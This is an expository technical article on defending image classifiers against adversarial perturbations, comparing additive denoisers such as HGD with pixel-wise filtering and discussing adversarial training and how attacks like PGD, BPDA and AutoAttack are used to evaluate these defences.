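# Pixel-wise filtering and additive denoising as defences against adversarial images, alone and with adversarial training

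## Adversarial perturbations, their strength, and two places to defend

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier assign the wrong label. People often can't tell the altered image from the original. The classifier is a neural network that turns pixel values into a score for each possible class (cat, lorry, the digit 7) and outputs the class with the highest score. Researchers have studied the effect in deep networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences, but later attacks broke most of them.

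A defender can alter the image before it reaches the classifier or change how the classifier is trained. The first approach, pre-processing, can use an additive denoiser, a network that predicts a correction for each pixel and adds it to the image, or pixel-wise filtering, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. The second, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images. Published results disagree on whether filtering beats adding, and on whether either helps when the classifier is adversarially trained. Most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers attacked the systems they tested.

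### Computing an attack

Let I be a clean image, y its correct label and φ the classifier. The loss J is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y; the usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvFilter*, the paper that proposed pixel-wise filtering as a defence, write the attacker's problem in the standard way:

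$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta'} \; J(\phi(I+\delta'),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that does the most damage within a limit. The norm in the constraint measures the largest single change, so, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains, the attacker cannot change any individual pixel by more than ε, the perturbation strength. The attacker can still change any number of pixels.

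Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large network, so attackers climb the loss in small steps. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. (Despite the name it ascends, since the attacker wants a larger loss.) One step is

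$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\phi(x_t), y))\big)$$

PGD starts from the clean image or, more often, from a random point within ε of it. A forward pass through the network computes the loss for the current image, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every value by the same amount α, up where an increase would raise the loss and down where it would lower it. The projection Π, which for this kind of limit is clipping, then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit, and any value outside the valid range of an image back inside it. PGD then repeats these steps from the new image.

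On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with a limit of 8 grey levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. If the attack starts from the clean image and a pixel has a value of 100, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, but clipping returns it to 108, where it stays until the sign of the gradient flips.

Attacks that take more steps can lower accuracy further. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of full size ε. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under that attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all at the same strength. These percentages are robust accuracies, the share of images classified correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the share classified correctly without an attack.

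### Perturbation strength in grey levels

Papers on filtering and denoising mostly give ε on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Each colour channel of an 8-bit image runs from 0 to 255, so multiplying ε by 255 converts it to grey levels. The most common strength on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives it as 8/256, which also rounds to 0.031.

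The table shows the conversion alongside the accuracy of undefended classifiers. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracies by running 40 steps of PGD against ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, on 1,000 images at each strength. The images come from the NeurIPS-2017 DEV set, a competition dataset compatible with the large ImageNet collection.

| ε (0–1 scale) | Grey levels (of 255) | Undefended accuracy, NeurIPS-2017 DEV | Undefended accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
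|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 86.6% | 92.7% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 60.5% | 86.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 26.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 1.8% | 60.3% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0% | 7.5% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 8/255 = 0.031 | 8 | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 0% | 0% |

A perturbation of a quarter of one grey level lowers the classifier's accuracy from 91.3% to 26.8% on the photographs but by less than nine percentage points on CIFAR-10, so attack strengths are hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. Perturbations this weak are also slightly unrealistic, because saving the attacked copy of an 8-bit image in the same format rounds away every change of less than half a grey level. They work only on software that passes unrounded values to the network.

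In the CIFAR-10 column, accuracy rises from 91.8% to 92.7% under the weakest attack, although an attack should not improve it. The most likely explanation is that the 1,000 images differ between attack strengths, and a difference of one percentage point is within chance for samples of that size.

Strong perturbations are easy to see. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a handwritten MNIST digit at a strength of 0.3, but that 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. A strength of 0.5 is too high for a meaningful test. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier can identify except by guessing. If a defence's reported accuracy at 0.5 is better than guessing, the attack used to test it did not work properly.

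### Cleaning the input

A pre-processing defence puts a function g in front of a trained classifier φ, so that the system computes φ(g(x)) instead of φ(x). The classifier's owner does not have to retrain it, and one pre-processor may work for several classifiers.

Work on image cleaning commonly measures success by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the cleaned image with the original. With pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

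$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. The unit is the decibel, and higher means closer. If every value is off by 8/255 the PSNR is about 30 dB; if every value is off by 0.001 it is 60 dB.

PSNR is a poor guide to whether the classifier will be right. An attack at ε = 0.01 leaves an image with a PSNR of at least 40 dB, and the undefended ResNet50 did not classify one such photograph correctly. Random noise of the same size would give the same PSNR but do far less harm, because PSNR measures only the size of the errors and the attacker chooses their pattern to mislead the classifier.

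### Retraining the model

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights θ. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\phi_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep the average loss low even under the worst attack. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and makes an ordinary training update on the attacked copies. The update changes the network, so the trainer runs PGD against the new version for the next batch.

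To justify training on attacked images, Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at a solution of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, whose activation functions have kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Their evidence is the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

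Adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, but gave it 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. It is also slow, since every update needs several extra passes through the network, and Athalye and colleagues point out that training on one kind of perturbation gives limited protection against others. Still, when they re-examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, adversarial training was one of only two whose claimed robustness they could not reduce.

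### Which network the attacker aimed at

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another. An adaptive attack computes it on the whole defended system, including the pre-processor, with full knowledge of how it works. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for pre-processors in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, using the terms "oblivious" and "full".

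In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has complete access to a model, but the term does not specify whether that model is the classifier alone or the classifier with its defence. Huang and colleagues call their PGD attack white-box because it uses the classifier's own gradients, but they compute it on the classifier alone and denoise the resulting images afterwards. Because the attack is computed without the denoiser, it is a transfer attack on the defended system.

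The damage a perturbation does depends on which network it was computed on. Mądry and colleagues tested this on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which has 87.3% clean accuracy, using seven steps of PGD at strength 8/255 throughout. Accuracy fell to 86.0% with perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy, to 64.2% with those from a second, independently adversarially trained copy, and to 50.0% with those computed on the network itself.

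A pre-processor can widen the gap further. PGD run on the classifier alone produces a perturbation δ tuned to that classifier's gradients. The pre-processor disrupts this perturbation, and accuracy recovers. This shows only that the pre-processor defeats that particular δ. An attacker who knows about the pre-processor g maximises J(φ(g(I+δ)), y) instead, and looks for a perturbation that survives the cleaning or becomes harmful because of it.

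PixelDefend changes an image to make it more probable under a generative model, then classifies the result. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031 and dismissed an attack on the full system as too computationally demanding. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to 9%.

Carlini and colleagues conclude from such cases that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They still see a use for transfer attacks as a check on the adaptive attack. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with a substitute network can, so if the transfer attack does more damage than the adaptive attack, the adaptive attack is faulty.

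### Tools for attacking a defended system

PGD needs gradients, but a pre-processor that rounds pixel values or compresses the image as a JPEG doesn't provide useful ones, because its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Athalye and colleagues introduced the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack such defences. The attacker runs the real pre-processor on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Since a cleaned image resembles its input, g(x) ≈ x, the simplest approximation is the identity. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps.

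BPDA can fail. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) trained networks to approximate various image transformations and found the resulting attack weaker than one that approximated every transformation with the identity. A defence may therefore survive BPDA only because the approximation was poor. Attacks on additive denoisers and pixel-wise filters built from neural networks seldom need BPDA, because additions and weighted sums are differentiable.

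Other defences act at random, for instance by resizing the image by an unpredictable amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages over n draws r₁ to rₙ:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r[\phi_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x \phi_{r_i}(x)$$

One defence of this sort, random resizing and padding, kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet against the strongest attack its developers tried. They said an attack that accounted for more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues later used EoT to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero at a perturbation strength of 0.031.

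All this leaves a lot to the skill and patience of the evaluator, who is often also the inventor of the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to take the discretion away. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls;
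- the same procedure aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores (cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network is extremely confident);
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help.

Using different attacks can reveal weaknesses that a single attack misses. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests kept 89.5% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. For all but one of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

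Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) doubt that any fixed procedure could be the strongest. They broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against some adaptive attack, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) likewise recommends attacks built for the particular defence when defences adjust themselves to each image at test time. AutoAttack has nonetheless become a common benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as popular. When AutoAttack targets only the bare classifier and the resulting images are then passed through a denoiser, it is a transfer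 attack.

### What it means for gains to add up

Suppose that under some stated attack an undefended classifier scores 5%, the same classifier behind a denoiser 15%, and an adversarially trained classifier 45%. (The numbers are invented.) The denoiser gains 10 points and adversarial training gains 40. The gains add up if the two together gain at least 50, which means a combined accuracy of 55% or more. In general, with A for accuracy,

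$$A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{none}} \;\ge\; (A_{\text{denoiser}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{training}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

A combined accuracy of 48% would fail this test but still support the weaker claim that the combination beats the better of the two defences. At 40% even the weaker claim would be false, and the system's owner would do well to remove the denoiser. The word "additive" in "additive denoiser" means only that the denoiser adds a correction to pixel values. Its gains in accuracy might not add up, even if a filter's do.

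The four accuracies must come from the same images at the same attack strength, and for a claim about adaptive attacks, each attack must be computed on the system it targets. A denoiser's score under a transfer attack cannot be added to a classifier's score under an adaptive one. If each defence alone raises accuracy from 5% to 60%, the combination would have to reach 115% for the gains to add up, which is impossible. When each defence already scores high under a weak attack, the stronger claim that the gains add up cannot hold, however well the combination works.

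Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, shows how much a defence's measured accuracy can depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation strength of 0.031, the original paper reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training, compared with about 47% for adversarial training alone. The combination clearly beat either defence by itself, though it fell short of the 97% expected if their gains over a near-zero undefended baseline had added fully. Athalye and colleagues then attacked with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination, well below adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same reversal in many of the combined defences they examined. They attribute it to training with an attack that often fails to find harmful perturbations, so the network does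 not learn to withstand an attack that succeeds.

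## The case for adding a predicted correction to the image

An attacked image is the original plus a small perturbation, so an obvious remedy is to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. Researchers developed this idea between 2014 and 2017, and its best-known version won a 2017 Google Brain competition. Nearly all the accuracies below come from transfer attacks.

### Rebuilding digits with an autoencoder

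Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, cleaned attacked MNIST digits with autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. Theirs reduced a digit's 784 pixels to 128 numbers and expanded these back to 784 pixels. They trained it to turn attacked digits into the originals and to return clean digits unchanged.

Without protection, the classifiers got almost every attacked digit wrong. After the autoencoder cleaned the images, the error rate was between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder was trained on perturbations computed on a different classifier.

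Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as one network and attacked it. The attack needed roughly half as much distortion as attacking the classifiers alone, 0.038 to 0.051 on their measure compared with 0.084 to 0.098. They suspected that the autoencoder had blind spots because it was trained without regard to the classification task. Liao, Liang and colleagues later used the classifier to train their denoiser, but they did not repeat the attack on the combined network.

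### Predicting the correction instead of the image

Write I* = I + δ for the attacked image. An additive denoiser D outputs one number for every colour value in the image, and the cleaned image is

$$\hat I = I^* + D(I^*)$$

The cleaning is perfect if D(I*) = −δ. Suppose a pixel had the value 100 and the attacker raised it to 108. The denoiser should output −8. If it outputs −6, the cleaned value is 102, and an error of 2 remains in the direction the attacker chose.

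The argument for predicting only the correction comes from ordinary image denoising. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, point out that a noisy image is already very close to the clean one, especially when the noise is weak. A network that outputs the whole image must therefore learn to copy its input almost exactly, which is hard with many layers, while one that outputs the correction only has to produce values close to zero. In their experiments, predicting the correction also made training faster and more stable. This argument applies well to adversarial perturbations, which are usually smaller than the random noise that such denoisers remove.

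*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to adversarial images. Its method, usually called HGD, is the main example of an additive denoiser. In 2021, Huang and colleagues used HGD's formula and losses as the baseline for filtering.

HGD's denoiser is a U-Net, a network with a contracting and an expanding half. The contracting half has 14 convolutional layers and halves the resolution four times, so its last layers draw on large parts of the image but retain little fine detail. The expanding half doubles the resolution step by step, and at each step it also receives the features that the contracting half computed at the same resolution. These features arrive through what Liao and colleagues call lateral connections, which carry fine detail past the low-resolution middle of the network. A final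 layer turns the result into the correction, which the network adds to the attacked image.

Liao and colleagues also built an autoencoder without the lateral connections that redraws the whole image. On clean photographs, it lowered the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, from 76.7% to 58.3%, while the U-Net lowered it only to 75.3%. The autoencoder's average pixel error was about 0.036 whether or not the image had been attacked, twice the error of 0.018 that an attack at 4/255 caused. The two networks differed in both the lateral connections and the predicted correction, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

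### How small leftover errors grow

Liao and colleagues first trained both networks with an image-level loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of the cleaned image and the original:

$$L_{\text{img}} = \|\hat I - I\|_1$$

Against attacks on Inception v3 at 16/255, the U-Net removed more than half of the average pixel error, reducing it from 0.044 to 0.016, while the autoencoder only reduced it to 0.036. Yet the classifier recognised only 13.8% of the U-Net's images, no improvement on the 14.4% it recognised without any cleaning. It recognised 36.7% of the autoencoder's images.

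To find out why, they followed the error through the classifier. For each layer l they computed

$$E_l = \frac{\|\phi_l(\hat I) - \phi_l(I)\|_1}{\|\phi_l(I)\|_1}$$

where φ_l is the output of layer l. The value is the size of the disturbance relative to the undisturbed features. They averaged it over 30 attacked images and compared it with the same quantity for images containing random noise. At the input, the cleaned images were much closer to the originals than the attacked ones. The remaining error then grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was far above the level for random noise and close to that for uncleaned images. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect.

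An attacker's errors grow more than random ones when a network sums its inputs. For example, a unit might add up 27 inputs, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, with weights of +1 or −1. If every input is off by e and each error has the same sign as its weight, the total is off by 27e. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about 5e. Later layers add up many such totals, so the difference can widen further.

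The attacker chose the signs of the perturbation, and an incomplete correction leaves many of them unchanged. When Liao and colleagues plotted the predicted perturbation against the real one, the fitted line for the image-level denoiser had a slope below 1, meaning that the denoiser left a weaker copy of the perturbation in the image. A weak perturbation can still fool a classifier, as it did the undefended ResNet50.

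*Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) later gave the same account of how small input errors lead to wrong classifications. It adds that restoring the clean image exactly is not a well-defined goal, because two different clean images can lead to the same attacked image.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

If the damage happens in the upper layers, the denoiser can learn to reduce the error there. HGD keeps the same U-Net and replaces the image-level loss with a semantic-level one:

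$$L_{\text{sem}} = \|\phi_l(\hat I) - \phi_l(I)\|_1$$

In training, the cleaned image and the original both pass through the classifier. The gradient of the difference between the two results flows back through the classifier into the denoiser, and only the denoiser's weights change.

Liao and colleagues tried three versions of the denoiser, each trained with a different loss. The feature-guided denoiser's loss compares the last convolutional layer's outputs for the cleaned and original images. The logit-guided denoiser's loss compares their logits, the raw class scores that the classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. The label-guided denoiser is instead trained to minimise the classifier's ordinary loss on the cleaned image, so it is the only one that needs correct labels.

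The training set contained 210,000 attacked images, made by attacking each of 30,000 ImageNet photographs in seven ways at strengths from 1 to 16 grey levels. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and iterated versions with two, four or eight steps, computed on Inception v3 and two other networks, singly or together. The test used 10,000 other photographs under the single-step and four-step attacks. The table gives the average over these two attacks.

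| Defence of Inception v3 | Clean | Attack on Inception v3, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v3, 16/255 | Attack on Inception v4, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, image-level loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
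| U-Net, label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

The second and fourth rows are the best evidence for the semantic-level loss. The network and training images are the same in both, and changing only the loss raises accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2% under the strongest attack on Inception v3. The choice among the three semantic versions matters much less. Liao and colleagues made the logit-guided version their default because it balances clean and robust accuracy well.

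The label-guided denoiser is more accurate under a weak attack (75.8%) than on clean images (74.9%), possibly because of label leaking. A single-step perturbation depends on the class it was computed to attack, so a network trained with labels can learn to predict the class from the perturbation.

Ensemble adversarial training, in the last row, trains the classifier on attacked images computed on several other networks. The logit-guided denoiser beats it in every attacked column, by up to 11 percentage points. The denoiser also needed fewer than 30 training passes over 210,000 images, while the adversarially trained classifier needed about 200 passes over 1.2 million. Liao and colleagues conclude that learning to denoise is much easier than learning to classify and resist attacks at the same time. Their count leaves out training the classifier that the denoiser protects, though anyone who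 already has a classifier can skip that step.

All these attacks were computed on an undefended classifier. Liao and colleagues call those on Inception v3 white-box, but acknowledge in a footnote that an earlier definition would class them as "oblivious". The attacks were also weak. They left the undefended Inception v3 with 14% accuracy at 16 grey levels out of 255, whereas 40 steps of projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' ResNet50 to 0% at 2.6 grey levels.

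### An independent test of the semantic-level loss

Huang and colleagues trained additive denoisers with both kinds of loss and tested them under that 40-step attack, computed on the classifier alone. On the NeurIPS-2017 photographs at an attack strength of 0.001, ResNet50's accuracy was 26.8% without a denoiser, 29.5% with the image-level loss and 53.2% with the semantic-level loss. For another classifier, VGG16, the figures were 25.4%, 25.4% and 41.5%. The image-level denoiser for VGG16 left accuracy almost unchanged at every strength, as if it had learned to output a correction of zero.

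The losses rank in the same order as in Liao and colleagues' work, but the protection is weaker. With the semantic-level loss, ResNet50 scored 8.3% at a strength of 0.003 and 0.2% at 0.01, whereas HGD had kept about 75% even at the higher strength of 4/255 (0.016). On CIFAR-10, the semantic-level loss made almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues used a stronger attack than the earlier study, trained on 5,000 clean photographs instead of 30,000, and used training attacks of twelve strengths from 0.0001 to 0.5. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, but HGD's high scores evidently depend on the training set, the test attack or both.

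### More noise, better classification

Liao and colleagues found that the logit-guided denoiser's output was further from the original image, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image was. The line fitted to the denoiser's predicted perturbations had a slope above 1, with wide scatter. They infer that the denoiser, which they call an "anti-adversarial transformer", removes part of the attacker's perturbation and adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify.

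Measurements by Huang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Given clean images, their additive denoiser with the semantic-level loss produced outputs with a PSNR of 30.1 dB. That is about as much disturbance as an attack at 8/255 causes, yet ResNet50's clean accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.6%.

A predicted correction might help only the classifier that guided the denoiser's training. To test this, Liao and colleagues placed the denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. Under attacks computed on Inception v3 at 16/255, the ResNet scored 38.4% alone, 71.7% with this denoiser and 72.9% with one trained for it. Under attacks computed on Inception v4, the scores were 48.6%, 72.7% and 74.6%. The denoiser trained with Inception v3 therefore protects the ResNet almost as well as the ResNet's own. However, none of these attacks was computed on the ResNet, with or without a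 denoiser, so this is an easier test than the one for Inception v3.

They also trained a denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy under the attacks on Inception v3 at 16/255 rose from 15.3% to 65.7%, so the denoiser had not simply memorised what each class looks like.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, in which each defence was tested against other teams' attacks. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs, at strengths of 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels, and then ran every defence on the resulting images. Teams entered 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed at any wrong class and 65 that aimed at a particular one.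 The attackers did not know which classifiers they would face and had no access to the defences' gradients.

HGD came first with a score of 95.3%, averaged over all attacks that ran without failures, and the runner-up scored 92.4%. The organisers' best baseline, a classifier with ensemble adversarial training, came 56th with 77.3%. HGD took about 50 seconds to process 100 images, while the next four teams' defences took between 86 and 127 seconds.

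For the winning entry, Liao and colleagues trained a feature-guided denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the four sets of class scores. Two of the classifiers had already undergone ensemble adversarial training. The result shows that a denoiser can be part of a strong system that includes adversarial training, but the competition did not test the parts separately, so how much the denoisers contributed to the 95.3% is unknown.

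A defence can also raise its average over many attacks by doing well against weak ones. After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues computed each defence's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most. The highest was 53.6%, for a defence that had finished 24th. HGD's was 11.8%, so one of the competing teams had defeated it on most images without its gradients. Athalye and Carlini (2018) used the gradients in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* and reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% at 4/255.

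*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still introduces HGD by discussing error amplification and the method's first-place finish.

### Two cleaners that generate a new image

Papers on denoising often compare their results with those of two other learned methods for cleaning images, APE-GAN and the neural representation purifier (NRP). Both output a complete new image instead of a correction.

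*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) appeared in July 2017, five months before HGD. It is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator shrinks an attacked image through a few layers, then expands it into a new image. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's images from clean originals. The generator's loss combines the squared pixel error with a term that penalises images that the discriminator identifies as generated, and it does not use the classifier.

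Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN on single-step attacks and tested it with perturbations computed on the undefended classifier. On ImageNet at 8/255, it raised Inception v3's accuracy on attacked images from 27.1% to 59.9%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points, from 77.1% to 76.0%, whereas the autoencoder of Liao and colleagues had lowered the same classifier's clean accuracy by 18 points. A network can therefore redraw an image without a large loss of clean accuracy. One difference is that APE-GAN's generator halves the resolution three times instead of four, which leaves more detail in the middle of the network.

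Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) deliberately left the additive shortcut out of NRP, the purifier they present in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*. They accept that a direct connection from input to output helps in tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs, but argue that in a defence it may carry the attacker's pattern into the cleaned image. NRP therefore builds the output from scratch. During training, an attack looks for perturbations that distort the features of a fixed VGG network as much as possible, and the purifier learns to restore those features. The loss also has a pixel term and a discriminator term. The purifier learned nothing useful without the feature term, while removing the pixel term did only slight harm. This supports Liao and colleagues' choice of a semantic-level loss, even for a network that does not add a correction to its input.

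Naseer and colleagues tested the three cleaners in front of a classifier with ensemble adversarial training, using attacks at strengths up to 16/255. Single-step attacks computed on several networks together succeeded on 4.9% of images with HGD, 32.0% with APE-GAN and 3.7% with NRP. A newer attack, designed to transfer between networks, succeeded on 82.6%, 74.5% and 31.9%, respectively. HGD, which had been trained on the first kind of attack, was almost as good as NRP against it but worse than APE-GAN against the newer one.

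This doesn't settle whether the shortcut is the cause, because NRP differs from HGD in its training attacks as well as its architecture, and Naseer and colleagues did not test NRP with the shortcut restored. Liao and colleagues had written that HGD's ability depends on how representative its training attacks are, and had suggested generating new attacks during training, as NRP later did.

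## The case for filtering each pixel with its own kernel

An additive denoiser has to estimate how much the attacker raised or lowered each pixel. A filter can remove much of a perturbation without that estimate, because when the attacker has raised some pixels and lowered others, the changes partly cancel in a weighted sum. But averaging also blurs the image, so a good filter needs different weights in different places. Pixel-wise filtering trains a neural network to predict the weights for each pixel.

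### One kernel for the whole image

Let I*_q be the value of the attacked image at pixel q. A linear filter computes

$$\hat I_p = \sum_{q \in N(p)} w_{p,q}\, I^*_q$$

where N(p) is the neighbourhood of pixel p, for instance the 3 × 3 square centred on it. The weights for one pixel form its kernel. The simplest filters use the same kernel everywhere. A box filter weights all the pixels in the neighbourhood equally, and a Gaussian filter gives more weight to those nearer the centre.

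Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*, explain why averaging neighbouring pixels works on ordinary noise. Most images change slowly from pixel to pixel, so neighbours usually have similar true values. Their noise is much less similar, so averaging cancels it while preserving the image.

Take a flat grey patch of value 0.5 to which an attacker has added a checkerboard of ±0.03, nearly eight grey levels:

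$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.53 & 0.47 & 0.53 \\ 0.47 & 0.53 & 0.47 \\ 0.53 & 0.47 & 0.53 \end{pmatrix}$$

With nine equal weights, the new centre value is (5 × 0.53 + 4 × 0.47)/9 = 0.5033, so the error at the centre falls from 0.03 to 0.03/9 = 0.0033. A Gaussian-style kernel with weights of 4/16 at the centre, 2/16 beside it and 1/16 at the corners removes the error, because the raised and the lowered pixels each receive half of the total weight. An additive denoiser would have to output −0.03 at this pixel and +0.03 at the next, while the filter uses the same weights for both.

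How much of the perturbation cancels depends on its pattern. If the attacker raises all nine pixels by 0.03, every kernel whose weights sum to 1 returns 0.53, so the filter removes none of the perturbation. An attacker who accounts for the filter can look for such smooth patterns.

The median filter, a common alternative, takes the middle value in the neighbourhood instead of a weighted sum. This removes isolated outliers and keeps edges sharp. It does nothing to the checkerboard, where five of the nine values are 0.53 and so is the median. Real perturbations are less regular. *IRAD* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a median filter on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255, computed on the undefended classifier. The filter raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 42.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 79.7%.

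### Why the kernel has to change at an edge

Suppose the left column of the patch belongs to a dark object with a value of 0.2, and the other two columns belong to a background with a value of 0.5. Even without an attack, averaging the nine pixels with equal weights changes the centre pixel from 0.5 to (3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5)/9 = 0.4. This error of 0.1 is more than three times the size of the perturbation the filter should remove.

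A better kernel for this pixel gives the left column no weight and the other six pixels 1/6 each. With the checkerboard present, three of those six are too high and three too low, so the result is exactly 0.5. One pixel further left, on the dark side of the edge, the same kernel would average the dark column with the background column and return about 0.35 instead of the correct 0.2. That pixel needs a kernel that gives no weight to the column on its right.

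The bilateral filter adapts its kernels in this way with a fixed rule. Tomasi and Manduchi gave the filter its name, though Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues, in *A Gentle Introduction to Bilateral Filtering and its Applications*, trace the idea to work from 1995. It weights each neighbour by how close it is and also by how similar its value is:

$$\hat I_p = \frac{1}{W_p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} G_{\sigma_s}(\|p-q\|)\; G_{\sigma_r}(I^*_p - I^*_q)\; I^*_q$$

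Here G_σ(x) is the bell curve exp(−x²/2σ²), and W_p is the sum of the weights, so dividing by it makes them sum to 1. The parameter σ_s sets how far the filter reaches across the image, and σ_r sets how different two values may be before the filter stops mixing them.

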